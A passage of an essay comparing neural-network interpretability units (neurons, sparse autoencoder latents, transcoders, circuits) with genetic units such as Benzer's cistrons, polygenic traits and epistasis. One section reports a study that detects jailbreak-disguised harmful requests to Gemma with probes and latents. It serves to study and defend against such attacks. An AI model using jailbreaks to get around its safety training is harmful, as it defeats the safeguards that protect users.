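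Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to read a neuron's output. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) describes it as a way of interpreting an activation by its average first-order effect on the model's present and future output. A matrix J gives the average change in the model's final state caused by a small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ. A second matrix, W, turns the final state into a score for every word in the vocabulary. Applying both to a neuron's output vector w gives WJw, a list of how much the neuron tends to promote each word. The highest-scoring words are a guide to what the neuron contributes.

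Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. The model's design doesn't guarantee this. A neuron's vector could have pointed halfway between "John" and "baseball", adding some of each every time the neuron fired, and superposition should produce many vectors like that. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when they move it to other layers, so the meaning doesn't seem to depend on a special arrangement with the next layer.

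The 1 per cent is a share of cases, not of neurons. If the mixed contributions all came from neurons that mix concepts one time in ten, then 10 per cent of neurons would mix concepts. The restriction to "at once" also matters, because it excludes a neuron that adds one concept when positive and an unrelated one when negative.

A more serious worry is that the J-lens describes everything in terms of words. This helps make the John neuron look unified, although its two uses share little besides a spelling and it is debatable whether "John" is one concept. The lens is also a linear approximation averaged over many contexts, so it may miss what a neuron does in an unusual one. It would also work poorly on something like Smith's loop counter, which doesn't favour any particular word.

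The second part of Shone and Dunlap's study avoids some of these doubts by testing neurons on practical tasks. They picked out neurons by what activates them and what they add, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors steered a model's behaviour about as well as methods that need training. Neurons that were arbitrary mixtures would be much less useful for either task. But they chose promising neurons, so these results are only weak evidence about typical neurons.

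### Studies that still find polysemanticity everywhere

Other recent work seems to reach the opposite conclusion. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2026) reports that in several kinds of language model, even the neurons most strongly associated with a particular concept consistently respond to others too. Each concept tends to activate a given neuron within its own range, with little overlap between the ranges. For example, a neuron might have an activation of around 1 for legal texts and around 4 for baseball.

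Cammarata and his colleagues would notice the neuron's response to baseball and might treat the legal texts as weak activations. Both results can therefore be true of the same neuron, and the disagreement is about whether the lower range of activations matters. The neuron always adds the same vector, scaled by its activation, so a legal text makes it add a smaller amount of what it adds for baseball. The two ranges would have different meanings for the model only if something in a later layer responded specifically to the smaller amount, rather than just responding more as the amount grew. This is possible because later layers aren't linear, but a consistent difference in activation doesn't show that it happens.

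*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) introduces a score for polysemantic units in image networks. For each channel of ResNet-50 (a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the image), Gupta and Kumar collected the 50 image patches that activate it most and sorted them into two to five clusters. The score multiplies three quantities: how well separated the clusters are, how closely they match the labels of the images, and how clearly each cluster fits one description in words. Each quantity runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for chance, so a channel at chance level on all three scores 0.125. Channels scored substantially higher in the later of the two stages Gupta and Kumar studied. Pasting a patch that matched one of a channel's clusters into an image raised the channel's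 activation more than control patches did, so the clusters reflect patterns that do activate the channel.

A high score probably does not mean that a channel's meanings are unrelated. The third quantity compares each cluster's best description with its second best, but does not compare clusters with each other. A channel that detects wheels might have separate clusters for bicycles, buses and sports cars, all matching the labels and easy to name. It would then score highly, even though most people would say it detects a single concept. For the first quantity, Gupta and Kumar randomly rotate the data to estimate how much clustering to expect by chance. Because rotation preserves every distance, the rotated data should form clusters exactly as good as the real ones, so the comparison should reveal almost nothing.

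The recent studies use the same word for several different measurements.

| Study | What it examines | What counts as several meanings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, mostly at strong activations | More than one main job | About 90% have one |
| Tigges and colleagues | Circuits through neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Several important modes | Most have one, or one that dominates |
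| Shone and Dunlap | What neurons add to the output | Two unrelated concepts at once | About 1% of cases or fewer |
| *Neurons Speak in Ranges* | Size of activation for different concepts | A response to more than one concept | Consistently found, even in the most specific neurons |
| Gupta and Kumar | Image patches that most activate channels in ResNet-50 | Separate clusters that are easy to name | Higher in later layers |

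The John neuron could appear on either side of this table. It is polysemantic if we classify it by the texts that activate it, which include one cluster about hacking and another about the Bible, but it has one meaning if we classify it by its direct effect.

### Which kind of gene a neuron resembles

Most MLP neurons in recent language models, at least when they fire strongly, seem closer to a gene with one direct function than to the duck gene, which has more than one. Various circumstances switch these neurons on, and their action can have various consequences, but each neuron usually does one recognisable thing itself. As with yeast genes, much of the apparent multiplicity disappears when researchers look at direct actions. This supports the encouraging reading of the genetic precedent, because a one-to-one assumption about neurons that most of the field had abandoned turns out to be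 closer to the truth than the evidence of 2023 suggested.

The reassurance is limited because Goodfire itself reports that some neurons do have additional, unrelated functions, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how many do on unusual inputs. The figures also depend on judgements about which concepts are related. Geneticists can often avoid that kind of judgement. Mutations that remove only one activity of *his-3* showed that its functions were separable, whether or not anyone thought its three reactions were similar.

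The nearest equivalent for a neuron would be to cut one group of its incoming or outgoing connections and see whether one supposed function disappears while the other remains. The modes of Tigges and colleagues are a step toward such a test, because they separate a neuron's functions by the connections each one uses. For the John neuron, we would need to check whether the later parts of the model that process password crackers use its output in the same way as those that process apostles.

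## Does choosing a better unit restore the one-to-one rule?

Biologists kept a version of Beadle's rule by replacing "enzyme" with "polypeptide" and changing what they meant by "gene". From the 1910s to the 1930s, according to the geneticist Portin, they took the gene to be the smallest unit of inheritance, mutation, function and recombination (the exchange of stretches between chromosomes). In *On the Topology of the Genetic Fine Structure*, Benzer (1959) showed that these units were not all the same. He mapped mutations in a virus with a method fine enough to separate neighbouring letters of DNA, and found that a function depended on a much longer stretch than the smallest mutations occupied. He therefore needed a way to find where one function ended and the next began.

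### How Benzer found the boundaries of a function

Benzer worked with T4, a virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli*. Standard T4 multiplies in two strains of the bacterium, B and K. Mutants with damage in a region called rII multiply in B but not in K. He wanted to know whether this region controls one function or several, and tested pairs of mutants in four steps:

1. Infect strain K with one mutant. It does not multiply.
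2. Infect strain K with the mutant and a standard virus together. The mutant now multiplies, because the standard virus supplies whatever it lacks.
3. Infect strain K with two different mutants together. If they lack different functions, each supplies what the other is missing, and they multiply. If they lack the same function, neither can supply it.
4. As a control, put both mutations into one virus and infect strain K with that virus and a standard one. The cell now contains the same two mutations in a different arrangement. If the viruses multiply, the mutations do no harm just by being present, so a failure in step 3 means that both mutants lack the same function.

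Geneticists call this a complementation test. The mutants r164, r168 and r638 show both possible outcomes. In the table, X and Y stand for the two functions needed for growth in strain K.

| Mutants in the same K cell | Who supplies X? | Who supplies Y? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| r164 (lacks X) and r638 (lacks Y) | r638 | r164 | The viruses multiply |
| r164 (lacks X) and r168 (lacks X) | Neither | Both | Almost no growth |

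Benzer could rule out that the viruses had recovered by recombination, in which two damaged copies exchange DNA to make one good one. The pair r164 and r638 grew well in K even though their mutations lie so close together that they rarely recombine. Another pair, r164 and r168, readily produced standard viruses by recombination in strain B but hardly grew in K.

All the rII mutants fell into two groups, A and B, apart from a few that lacked both functions. Any mutant in one group could supply the function missing from any mutant in the other. Benzer called the stretch of DNA behind each group a cistron.

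This definition does not mention enzymes or polypeptides, and Benzer did not have to know what the region did. Qiao (2025), in *Active Inactive RLL*, explains that rII turned out to protect T4 from a defence that strain K carries, and that the geneticist Edward Lewis had developed the test earlier, in flies. Because the cistron was defined independently of polypeptides, "one cistron, one polypeptide" was a claim that chemists could check and might have refuted. If biologists had defined a gene as whatever specifies one polypeptide, the rule would have been true by definition.

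The test's results also agreed with other evidence. Benzer arranged 145 mutants in a line using only recombination tests, which show whether two mutations overlap. Mutants that failed to restore each other lay together in one segment of this map, though nothing in the design of the two tests guaranteed that they would.

One cistron does not always match one polypeptide. The bread mould's *pyr-3* gene specifies a single polypeptide but behaves like two cistrons. Two differently damaged copies of the same polypeptide can also sometimes join to make a protein that partly works. Biologists could recognise these exceptions because they had separate ways to identify the function and the polypeptide.

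Geneticists still use the test to identify genes. *The genetic mapping and phenotypic analysis of Patronin F.1.1 in Drosophila melanogaster* (2025) paired a fly chromosome carrying an unidentified mutation with chromosomes missing known stretches of DNA. A chromosome missing one stretch could not make up for the mutation, but one missing only the first three quarters of that stretch could, so the damaged gene had to extend into the last quarter, which is about 18,500 letters long. Two *Patronin* mutants also failed to make up for the mutation, while two mutants of another gene in the region succeeded, which identified *Patronin* as the damaged gene.

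### From neurons to latents

Interpretability researchers made a similar move when they replaced neurons with the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In an early study of a one-layer language model, Bricken and colleagues judged the typical latent to be interpretable and found that some latents had specific effects on the model's output that no single neuron had. They trained the SAE only to reconstruct activations, so the effects on the output were a fair check on what the latents meant.

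Researchers soon trained SAEs on much larger models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Paulo and Belrose (2025) write in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that many hoped to list every feature in a model, perhaps to check that it would never lie.

For that hope to hold, a dictionary must meet more conditions than Bricken and colleagues set. They wanted people to be able to describe what activates each latent, its effects to fit that description, and the latents together to account for much of what the layer does. Two very different dictionaries could meet all three conditions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) use "canonical" for a set of units that is also unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its units divides into smaller parts).

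Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, add that a one-to-one match between latents and concepts requires the right number of latents. If there are fewer latents than concepts, the dictionary must omit some concepts or combine several in one latent, and if there are more, some latents must go unused or duplicate others. Researchers choose the dictionary's size before training, and nobody knows the right number for a real model.

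### Larger dictionaries divide some latents and add others

Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of ordinary characters. A larger dictionary had three latents in its place: one for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for stretches that encode ordinary text. This is called feature splitting, and it need not be a problem, since a biologist can also study mammals in general or just bats. But it means the number of units depends on the size of the dictionary. More mutants gave Benzer a more detailed map, but all 145 still belonged to two functional groups.

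Leask and colleagues tested whether larger SAEs only divide the same information more finely or also capture information that smaller ones miss. They trained eight SAEs, with between 768 and 98,304 latents each, on one layer of GPT-2 Small and developed a method called stitching. They add a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measure how this changes the error in reconstructing the model's activations. If the error falls, the latent has added information the smaller SAE lacked. If it rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information, so the new latent has to replace old ones.

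Both things happened. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smallest SAE's error rose by 0.59, twice the rise in the SAE that had the latent. The smallest SAE was therefore incomplete, not just a coarser description of the same things.

The larger dictionaries had a different fault. Some of their latents each resembled several latents in a smaller SAE, as if the larger SAE had combined "blue" and "square" into "blue square". Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the 49,152 latent directions of a large one. The meta-SAE rebuilt each direction from a few of its own 2,304 entries. It rebuilt a latent for Albert Einstein from entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning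 with a capital E. A latent for rugby included entries for sport, Ireland and words beginning with R.

They then gave a language model the descriptions of these parts and asked it to pick the original latent out of five. It chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The parts are therefore informative, but they are incomplete, because the meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variation among the directions. Most of the list for Einstein would also fit Max Planck, and the missing 45 per cent may include whatever distinguishes them. The meta-SAE is also an SAE, with the same preference for sparse descriptions, so we have no better reason to call its entries atomic than to call the latents it divides atomic.

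### Absorption: a general latent with holes in it

Feature absorption is harder to notice than feature splitting, which at least leaves latents that do what their labels suggest. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a latent in an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B model that seemed to detect words beginning with S. It activated on most such words but not on "short". A second latent, which responded to variants of "short", activated instead.

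The cause is the penalty that makes an SAE sparse. Suppose the model represents "begins with S" and "is the word *short*" as two perpendicular directions, s and h, each of length 1. The activation for "short" then contains s + h. An SAE could rebuild it with two latents, one for each direction, both with strength 1. Or it could give the "short" latent the direction (s + h)/√2 and use that latent alone, with strength √2.

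| | Active latents | Sum of strengths | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents for S and "short" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| "Short" absorbs S | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

Both versions rebuild the activation perfectly, but training favours the second because it has a lower penalty. The general latent stays inactive because another latent already supplies its part of the activation.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy experiment with four features at right angles to one another and an SAE with exactly four latents. When the features appeared independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature appeared only with another, as "short" appears only with "begins with S", the general feature's latent did not activate on those inputs, and the specific feature's latent pointed toward the sum of both features' directions. So an SAE can get the units wrong even when true units exist, each has its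 own direction, and the SAE has the right number of latents.

In Gemma, the S component of the "short" latent affected the model's output. Ablating this latent made the model much worse at naming the first letter of "short", but the effect almost vanished when Chanin and colleagues first removed the S component from the latent. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries.

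Absorption violates the one-to-one assumption in both directions. The "short" latent has two functions, and many latents share the function of detecting an initial S. Absorption also matters for safety, because a latent that seems to detect deception could fail to activate on one kind of deception, and looking at the texts that do activate it would not reveal the gap.

### The same data, a different dictionary

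An SAE starts from random numbers, which a computer generates from a "seed". If the latents were the model's true units, changing the seed should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same data in the same order. An algorithm then paired off the 32,768 latents in each SAE so that the average similarity between partners was as high as possible. They counted a latent as shared if its input and output weights both led to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

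Only 42 per cent of the latents were shared. In a larger test, on Llama 3 8B with about 131,000 latents, the figure was 30 per cent. Even across nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents had clear meanings, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A researcher who trains a single SAE will therefore miss meaningful latents that another seed would have found.

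A more detailed study makes this look less arbitrary. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each latent from one run had a close match in the others. About 52 per cent of latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs, while about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. More training reduced this unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8 per cent.

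Switching off unstable latents also damaged the model's predictions much less than switching off stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable latents to allow for how rarely they fire. The unstable latents mostly responded to superficial things such as punctuation or word fragments.

Different runs often found different directions within the same region. Similarly, two surveyors can map a whole field using different pairs of axes, one running north and east and the other along the hedges, and neither pair is the correct one. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 features shared a two-dimensional plane and 80 others did not. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed. They failed to recover the 20 individually, although the planes they found tended to be similar. This explains how instability can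 arise, but it does not prove that every unstable latent in a language model arises that way.

Zhang and Wang found faults even among the SAE latents that matter most. In hundreds of SAEs, they measured each latent's dominance, its average share of the total activation across inputs. The most dominant latents were harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate one another. In a typical SAE with thousands of latents, the ten that fire most often account for 7.8 per cent of the activation on an input, and in some SAEs for more than 30 per cent. The two studies can both be right, because the stable half of a dictionary contains thousands of latents and a few dominant ones would barely affect its average. But an average that counts every latent equally makes a dictionary's latents look more interpretable and less duplicated than they are in use.

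### A practical test at Google DeepMind

An imperfect set of units might still be good enough for practical work. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that they had tested this by trying to detect harmful requests to a Gemma 2 model. Some of the requests were disguised with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safety training. The team used 4,046 examples for training and tested on 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

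They compared SAE latents with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns one direction from labelled examples. They expected the SAE to cope better with unfamiliar jailbreaks, since a few meaningful latents should be less likely than a whole vector of activations to pick up accidental patterns. Instead, the linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. No single latent could do the task even on the training examples. About 20 latents combined could, but they did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

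A probe trained on the SAE's reconstructed activations also did worse than one trained on the originals, so the SAE had probably discarded relevant information. It had no dedicated latent for harmful intent, a concept people care about, but the result doesn't conclusively show that the SAE missed a unit. The model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the probe could have succeeded by mixing many concepts.

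Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached similar conclusions about other classification tasks. In a post about the work, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they say that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the team compared them with a strong enough simple method.

Smith and colleagues gave basic SAE research lower priority but still found SAEs useful for exploring a model and spotting flaws in a dataset. They also doubted whether a model contains a set of "true concepts" for any SAE to find.

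### Better dictionaries, or something else to decompose

Some of these faults look fixable. Smith and colleagues find Matryoshka SAEs encouraging because a fairly small change in training greatly reduced absorption. A Matryoshka SAE contains nested dictionaries, and each has to reconstruct the activations using only its own latents. Suppose the smallest dictionary has room for a "begins with S" latent but not for a "short" latent. It then has no more specific latent to represent the S in "short", so the general one has to fire.

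Other designs depend less on the seed. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several on the same layer of GPT-2. The common TopK design keeps only a fixed number of the strongest latents for each input. At a setting that captured 90.2 per cent of the variation in the activations, 11.8 per cent of its latents were unstable. JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each latent, captured as much variation with 3.8 per cent unstable, but used somewhat more latents per input. The researchers also pooled the latents from several runs, kept the ones that reappeared most often and trained an SAE briefly from that starting point. It was more stable and rebuilt the activations nearly as well.

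Stability is desirable, but it can't show that the units are right. A training method could produce the same dictionary every time because of a bias built into it, just as libraries that shelve the same books alphabetically all get the same order, even though that order doesn't reflect how the books are related.

A transcoder uses a sparse dictionary to predict an MLP's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs the activations at one point in the model. Each transcoder latent therefore stands for a small piece of the MLP's calculation, with a condition that triggers it and a result that it adds. Researchers have used transcoders to trace how GPT-2 picks a number larger than an earlier one. Because this describes what a part does as well as what it responds to, it is closer to how Beadle thought about genes. But training a transcoder for sparsity creates the same pressure for "short"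 to absorb "begins with S", and Smith and colleagues did not expect transcoders to transform the field either.

A more thorough alternative is to decompose the weights. The weights are fixed after training, while the activations change with every input and depend on which texts the researcher collects. In outline, a researcher writes a weight matrix W as a sum of simpler matrices, W = W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₖ, and adjusts them until most can be removed for any given input without changing what the network does. A component that matters for arithmetic but not for French would be a candidate unit for arithmetic. Linsefors cites a method of this kind in arguing against superposition in MLP neurons.

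This is closer to genetics than an SAE is, because the effect of removing a part helps to define the part. It still relies on a preference for simple components and for using few at a time, and weighting these two preferences differently could divide the network differently. We don't yet know whether weight components are closer to canonical than SAE latents are.

Researchers can also give up on canonical units. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes of dictionary and choosing the one that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a list of the features that the model "truly" uses. There is some support for this attitude in biology, where researchers have managed without a single correct definition of a gene. *The emergence of the postgenomic gene* (2022) describes several definitions that biologists use side by side.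 Some textbooks define a gene as a stretch of DNA that encodes a polypeptide, while a more recent definition allows one gene to combine separate stretches with overlapping products. But biologists can usually say which DNA they mean and check what happens when they damage it. A researcher who wants to prove that a model has no dangerous feature also can't be so relaxed about units, because one dictionary might miss a feature that another contains.

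### Is there a complementation test for networks?

Changing from neurons to SAE latents has not restored the one-to-one rule, and interpretability has no equivalent yet of Benzer's test. An ablation is more like his first step, infecting strain K with a single mutant. It can show that a part is needed for some behaviour, but if ablating either of two parts spoils that behaviour, we can't tell whether they have the same function or different functions that are both necessary.

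Stitching is the closest in form to Benzer's test, because it combines parts of two dictionaries to see whether one supplies what the other lacks. But success in stitching is measured by how well the SAE reconstructs activations, which is what it was trained to do, while the growth of Benzer's viruses didn't depend on what he believed about genes. Leask and colleagues also had to choose how similar two latents must be to count as the same, and settled on 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma after exploring the data. Finally, Benzer combined mutant viruses, whereas stitching compares two descriptions of a network without damaging the network itself.

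The most encouraging evidence is that some independent measurements agree, as Benzer's map agreed with his functional groups. In the study by Gerasimov and colleagues, the latents that reappear across seeds also have more effect on the model's predictions and get better automatic explanations. SAE training doesn't directly reward any of these properties. So for roughly half of the latents in that dictionary, there is some reason to think that the SAE has found something in the model and not just a convenient description. But a latent that reappears reliably can still have two functions. In the toy SAE of Chanin and colleagues, one latent combined two features for a reason unrelated to the seed.

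A closer equivalent of Benzer's test is possible in principle, because researchers can copy a network and cut any connection in it. Suppose they suspect that a neuron or latent has two functions. Each function needs an incoming connection that switches the unit on and an outgoing connection that carries the result to a later part of the network. The researchers make two copies, cut an incoming connection in one and an outgoing connection in the other, and run both on the same text. The later layers then receive whatever signal either copy can still send along each outgoing connection.

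If both cuts damage the same function, neither copy can complete it. In one copy the unit never switches on, and in the other it switches on but its signal isn't passed on. If the cuts damage different functions, each copy can complete the one that the other has lost, and the network recovers. As with r164 and r638, the result would depend on what the network can do, not on whether a person finds the two functions similar.

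Such a test would be messier than Benzer's. Strain K gave him a single clear outcome, but researchers testing a network would have to choose which behaviours to measure and, because networks often lose performance gradually, how much recovery counts. Other units might also take over from a damaged one and hide the failure. Still, the test would define a unit without reference to sparsity or concepts, and researchers could then find out how many latents match a unit defined this way.

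## What happens when one function needs many units?

Haemoglobin and tryptophan synthase each need two genes, so biologists reworded their rule to fit. Rewording wouldn't have helped if each protein had needed a tiny contribution from thousands of genes. Both cases violate the second half of the one-to-one assumption, that each function has only one unit, but the case with thousands of genes would leave researchers with far more work.

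### Fixed roles in pyruvate dehydrogenase

Pyruvate dehydrogenase is a complex of three enzymes, each of which does a different step. E1 removes carbon dioxide from pyruvate and attaches the two remaining carbon atoms to a flexible arm. The arm swings to E2, which moves the two carbons onto a carrier molecule called coenzyme A. The arm then swings to E3, which restores it to its original chemical state so that it can pick up two more carbons.

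Biochemists can describe each enzyme's role, and losing each one stops the cycle at a different point. The same E3 also works in two related complexes, so damage to it can affect three functions. *Structures and comparison of endogenous 2-oxoglutarate and pyruvate dehydrogenase complexes* notes that mutations in the components of these complexes can lead to a dangerous build-up of acid and the loss of nerve cells.

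The arms' roles are less distinct. *Structure of the native pyruvate dehydrogenase complex* (Škerlová, Berndtsson and colleagues, 2021) describes the *E. coli* complex, whose core contains 24 copies of E2 with three arms each. Any of these 72 arms can substitute for another. A biochemist who disabled just one would probably see no effect, although the complex can't work without arms.

### Height and its 12,111 variants

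Height is a polygenic trait, meaning that many genetic variants each affect it slightly. Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues (2022), in *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, combined data from 5.4 million people and found 12,111 places where a one-letter difference in DNA goes with a difference in height. Together these variants account for about 40 per cent of the variation in height among people of European ancestry, or 0.0033 per cent each on average.

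To turn that into a length, suppose height within one sex has a standard deviation of 6.5 centimetres, so its variance is about 42 square centimetres. A variant with frequency *p* that adds *a* centimetres per copy contributes 2*p*(1 − *p*)*a*² to the variance. If *p* is one half and the contribution is 0.0033 per cent of 42, then each copy adds about half a millimetre.

Boyle, Li and Pritchard (2017), in *An expanded view of complex traits*, proposed the omnigenic model to explain why so many genetic variants affect a single trait. In this model, a few "core" genes affect the trait directly, but gene regulatory networks are so dense that any other gene active in the relevant cells is likely to affect the core genes. These other genes, called peripheral, vastly outnumber the core genes, so they account for most of the trait's heritability (the share of variation that comes from genetic differences).

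Liu, Li and Pritchard (2019), in *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance*, put the model in mathematical form. In outline, the genetic part of a trait is Σ βⱼxⱼ, where xⱼ is the activity of core gene j and βⱼ is its direct effect. Each xⱼ is a sum of the effects of variants near gene j and very many weak influences from the rest of the genome.

For most traits, nobody knows the core genes in advance, which makes the model hard to test. Sinnott-Armstrong, Naqvi and colleagues therefore studied three substances in the blood whose biology was already fairly clear, in *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* (2021). One was urate, a waste product that the kidneys remove. Eight of ten genes known to be involved in moving urate through the kidneys lay close to a variant strongly associated with urate levels. But apart from one variant with a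 large effect on urate, the main pathways explained only about 10 per cent of the heritability that the study could measure. The rest came from a background of roughly 10,000 variants for each substance. These results support the claim that core genes exist and explain little of the variation, but the study had no suitable data to test whether the other variants act by regulating the core genes.

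The omnigenic model resembles E. B. Wilson's holism but is more precise. The evidence on height doesn't support a claim as broad as Wilson's. The 12,111 variants cluster in segments that cover about 21 per cent of the genome, and they are denser near genes with a known role in growth. *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals* also found that the contribution of rarer variants to height came entirely from DNA close to the common variants already identified.

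A polygenic trait doesn't contradict Beadle's hypothesis either, because a urate transporter still has one function no matter how many other genes affect blood urate levels.

### Does anything add up the parts?

A distributed representation, in which many neurons jointly carry a concept, seems at first to resemble height, which many genes jointly influence. Suppose a network represents a concept by raising the activations of 1,000 neurons by the same small amount, and a later layer detects the concept by adding up those activations. Switching off one neuron lowers the total by 0.1 per cent, which a researcher could easily miss.

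Geneticists add up the effects of a person's height variants to get a polygenic score, which predicts height, but nothing in the body computes that total. The variants explain 40 per cent of the variation in height among people of European ancestry but only 10 to 20 per cent in other populations. In a neural network, a later layer may compute the total. If it does, the 1,000 neurons behave as one unit, and a researcher who describes them by a single direction can again match one unit to one function.

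A linear probe, the simple classifier that outperformed SAE latents at detecting harmful requests, could be either kind of sum. It finds a mixture of activations that predicts something, but its accuracy doesn't show that the network uses the same mixture. To test that, researchers have to change the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the network's behaviour changes as expected.

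A sum with fixed weights may also be too rigid a model. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome's Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* describes how human cells switch genes on by gathering proteins and stretches of DNA into a loose group. Its members interact weakly and briefly, and their arrangement differs even between two cells of the same type. If a concept in a neural network depended on different neurons in each context, neither a list of fixed roles nor a single direction would describe it well.

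### Concepts that need a plane or a curve

Some concepts seem to need more than one direction. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week in a circle. On an idealised circle with Monday as day 0, day k is at (cos(360°k/7), sin(360°k/7)).

| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
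| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

A circle is convenient for calculating with days. To move forward two days, a network can rotate the point by two sevenths of a turn, which takes Saturday to Monday. When Engels and colleagues changed a model's position on the circle, its answers to questions about adding days changed too, so the circle helps determine those answers.

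The first coordinate has the same value for Tuesday and Sunday, for Wednesday and Saturday, and for Thursday and Friday. A researcher who studied it alone might call it polysemantic. The axes are also arbitrary, because another pair at right angles would describe the same circle equally well. The natural unit is the plane that contains the circle. An SAE could assign a latent to each day, and all seven would be easy to label, but the list would leave out the order of the days, which the calculation depends on.

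Later work found more complicated shapes. In 2025 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters so far as a position along a curve that bends through several dimensions. Individual latents each respond to a stretch of the curve, so a researcher can describe the count either as a set of latents or as one continuous quantity. Goodfire reported the same year that Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, represents species on a curved surface, where distances along the surface correspond to how closely the species are related by evolution.

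These results count against the rule of one concept per direction. But each shape occupies a limited number of dimensions and has a clear purpose, unlike the thousands of scattered genetic variants that influence height. Researchers could keep a version of the rule by allowing a unit to be a plane or a curved surface.

### Why removing one part can mislead

Removing parts one at a time gives reliable results only if the parts act independently. Suppose a system has two parts, A and B, and produces an output of 10 when it works. The table compares a system in which either part is enough with one that needs both.

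| Parts working | Output if either part is enough | Output if both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 | 10 |
| A only | 10 | 0 |
| B only | 10 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

When either A or B is enough to produce the output, removing only one changes nothing. These results would suggest that neither part matters, although removing both eliminates the output. When both are necessary, removing either one lowers the output from 10 to 0, so adding the two effects makes the parts appear to contribute 20 to an output of only 10.

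Starting with neither part and restoring A alone gives the opposite results. The output rises by 10 when either part is enough and doesn't change when both are necessary. Doing both experiments therefore distinguishes the two systems. An experimenter who does only one may conclude that important parts are useless.

Another remedy is to average each part's effect over every possible order of removal. This average, called the Shapley value, is 5 for each part in both systems. The contributions now add up to 10, but they are the same whether the parts are substitutes or partners.

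Geneticists have a name for such interactions. Epistasis occurs when the effect of one gene depends on the state of another. On a scale where independent effects add up, they can measure it as

ε = f(A and B) − f(A only) − f(B only) + f(neither),

where f is the trait. For two independent genes, ε is zero. In the table it is −10 when either part is enough and +10 when both are necessary. Davis's bread mould provided a striking case, because a mutation that damaged the arginine pathway cured a *pyr-3* mutant's need for pyrimidines. Studied alone, that second mutation would have seemed to have nothing to do with pyrimidines.

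Duplicated genes are a common reason why deleting a gene has no effect. If a cell has two copies of a gene and either can do the job, the organism may grow normally until it loses both. Partly for this reason, yeast in a rich medium can survive the loss of any one of roughly four fifths of its genes. In 2016 Michael Costanzo and colleagues reported on more than 23 million yeast strains, each with mutations in two genes. About 550,000 strains grew worse than expected from the single mutants, and about 350,000 grew better. The test detected no interaction between the two genes in the remaining 96 per cent or so.

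### Backup heads in GPT-2

The language model GPT-2 small has parts that behave like duplicated genes. In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how it completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They traced the answer, "Mary", to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that one name appears twice. Others use this to steer a group of "name mover" heads away from the repeated name, and the name movers copy the remaining one. The heads divide the work as the parts of pyruvate dehydrogenase do, but they pass on information about the names instead of the two carbons.

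Wang and colleagues also found "backup" heads, which seemed to matter only after the name movers were disabled. Someone who tested heads one at a time would have missed these, but Wang and colleagues disabled whole groups, guided by what they already suspected the groups did.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured this problem with activation patching. They replaced a head's activation with the one it has on a different prompt with no repeated name, rather than switching the head off. They also did the reverse, running the model on that prompt and restoring the head's original activation. Both times they recorded the margin by which the model's output favored the right name.

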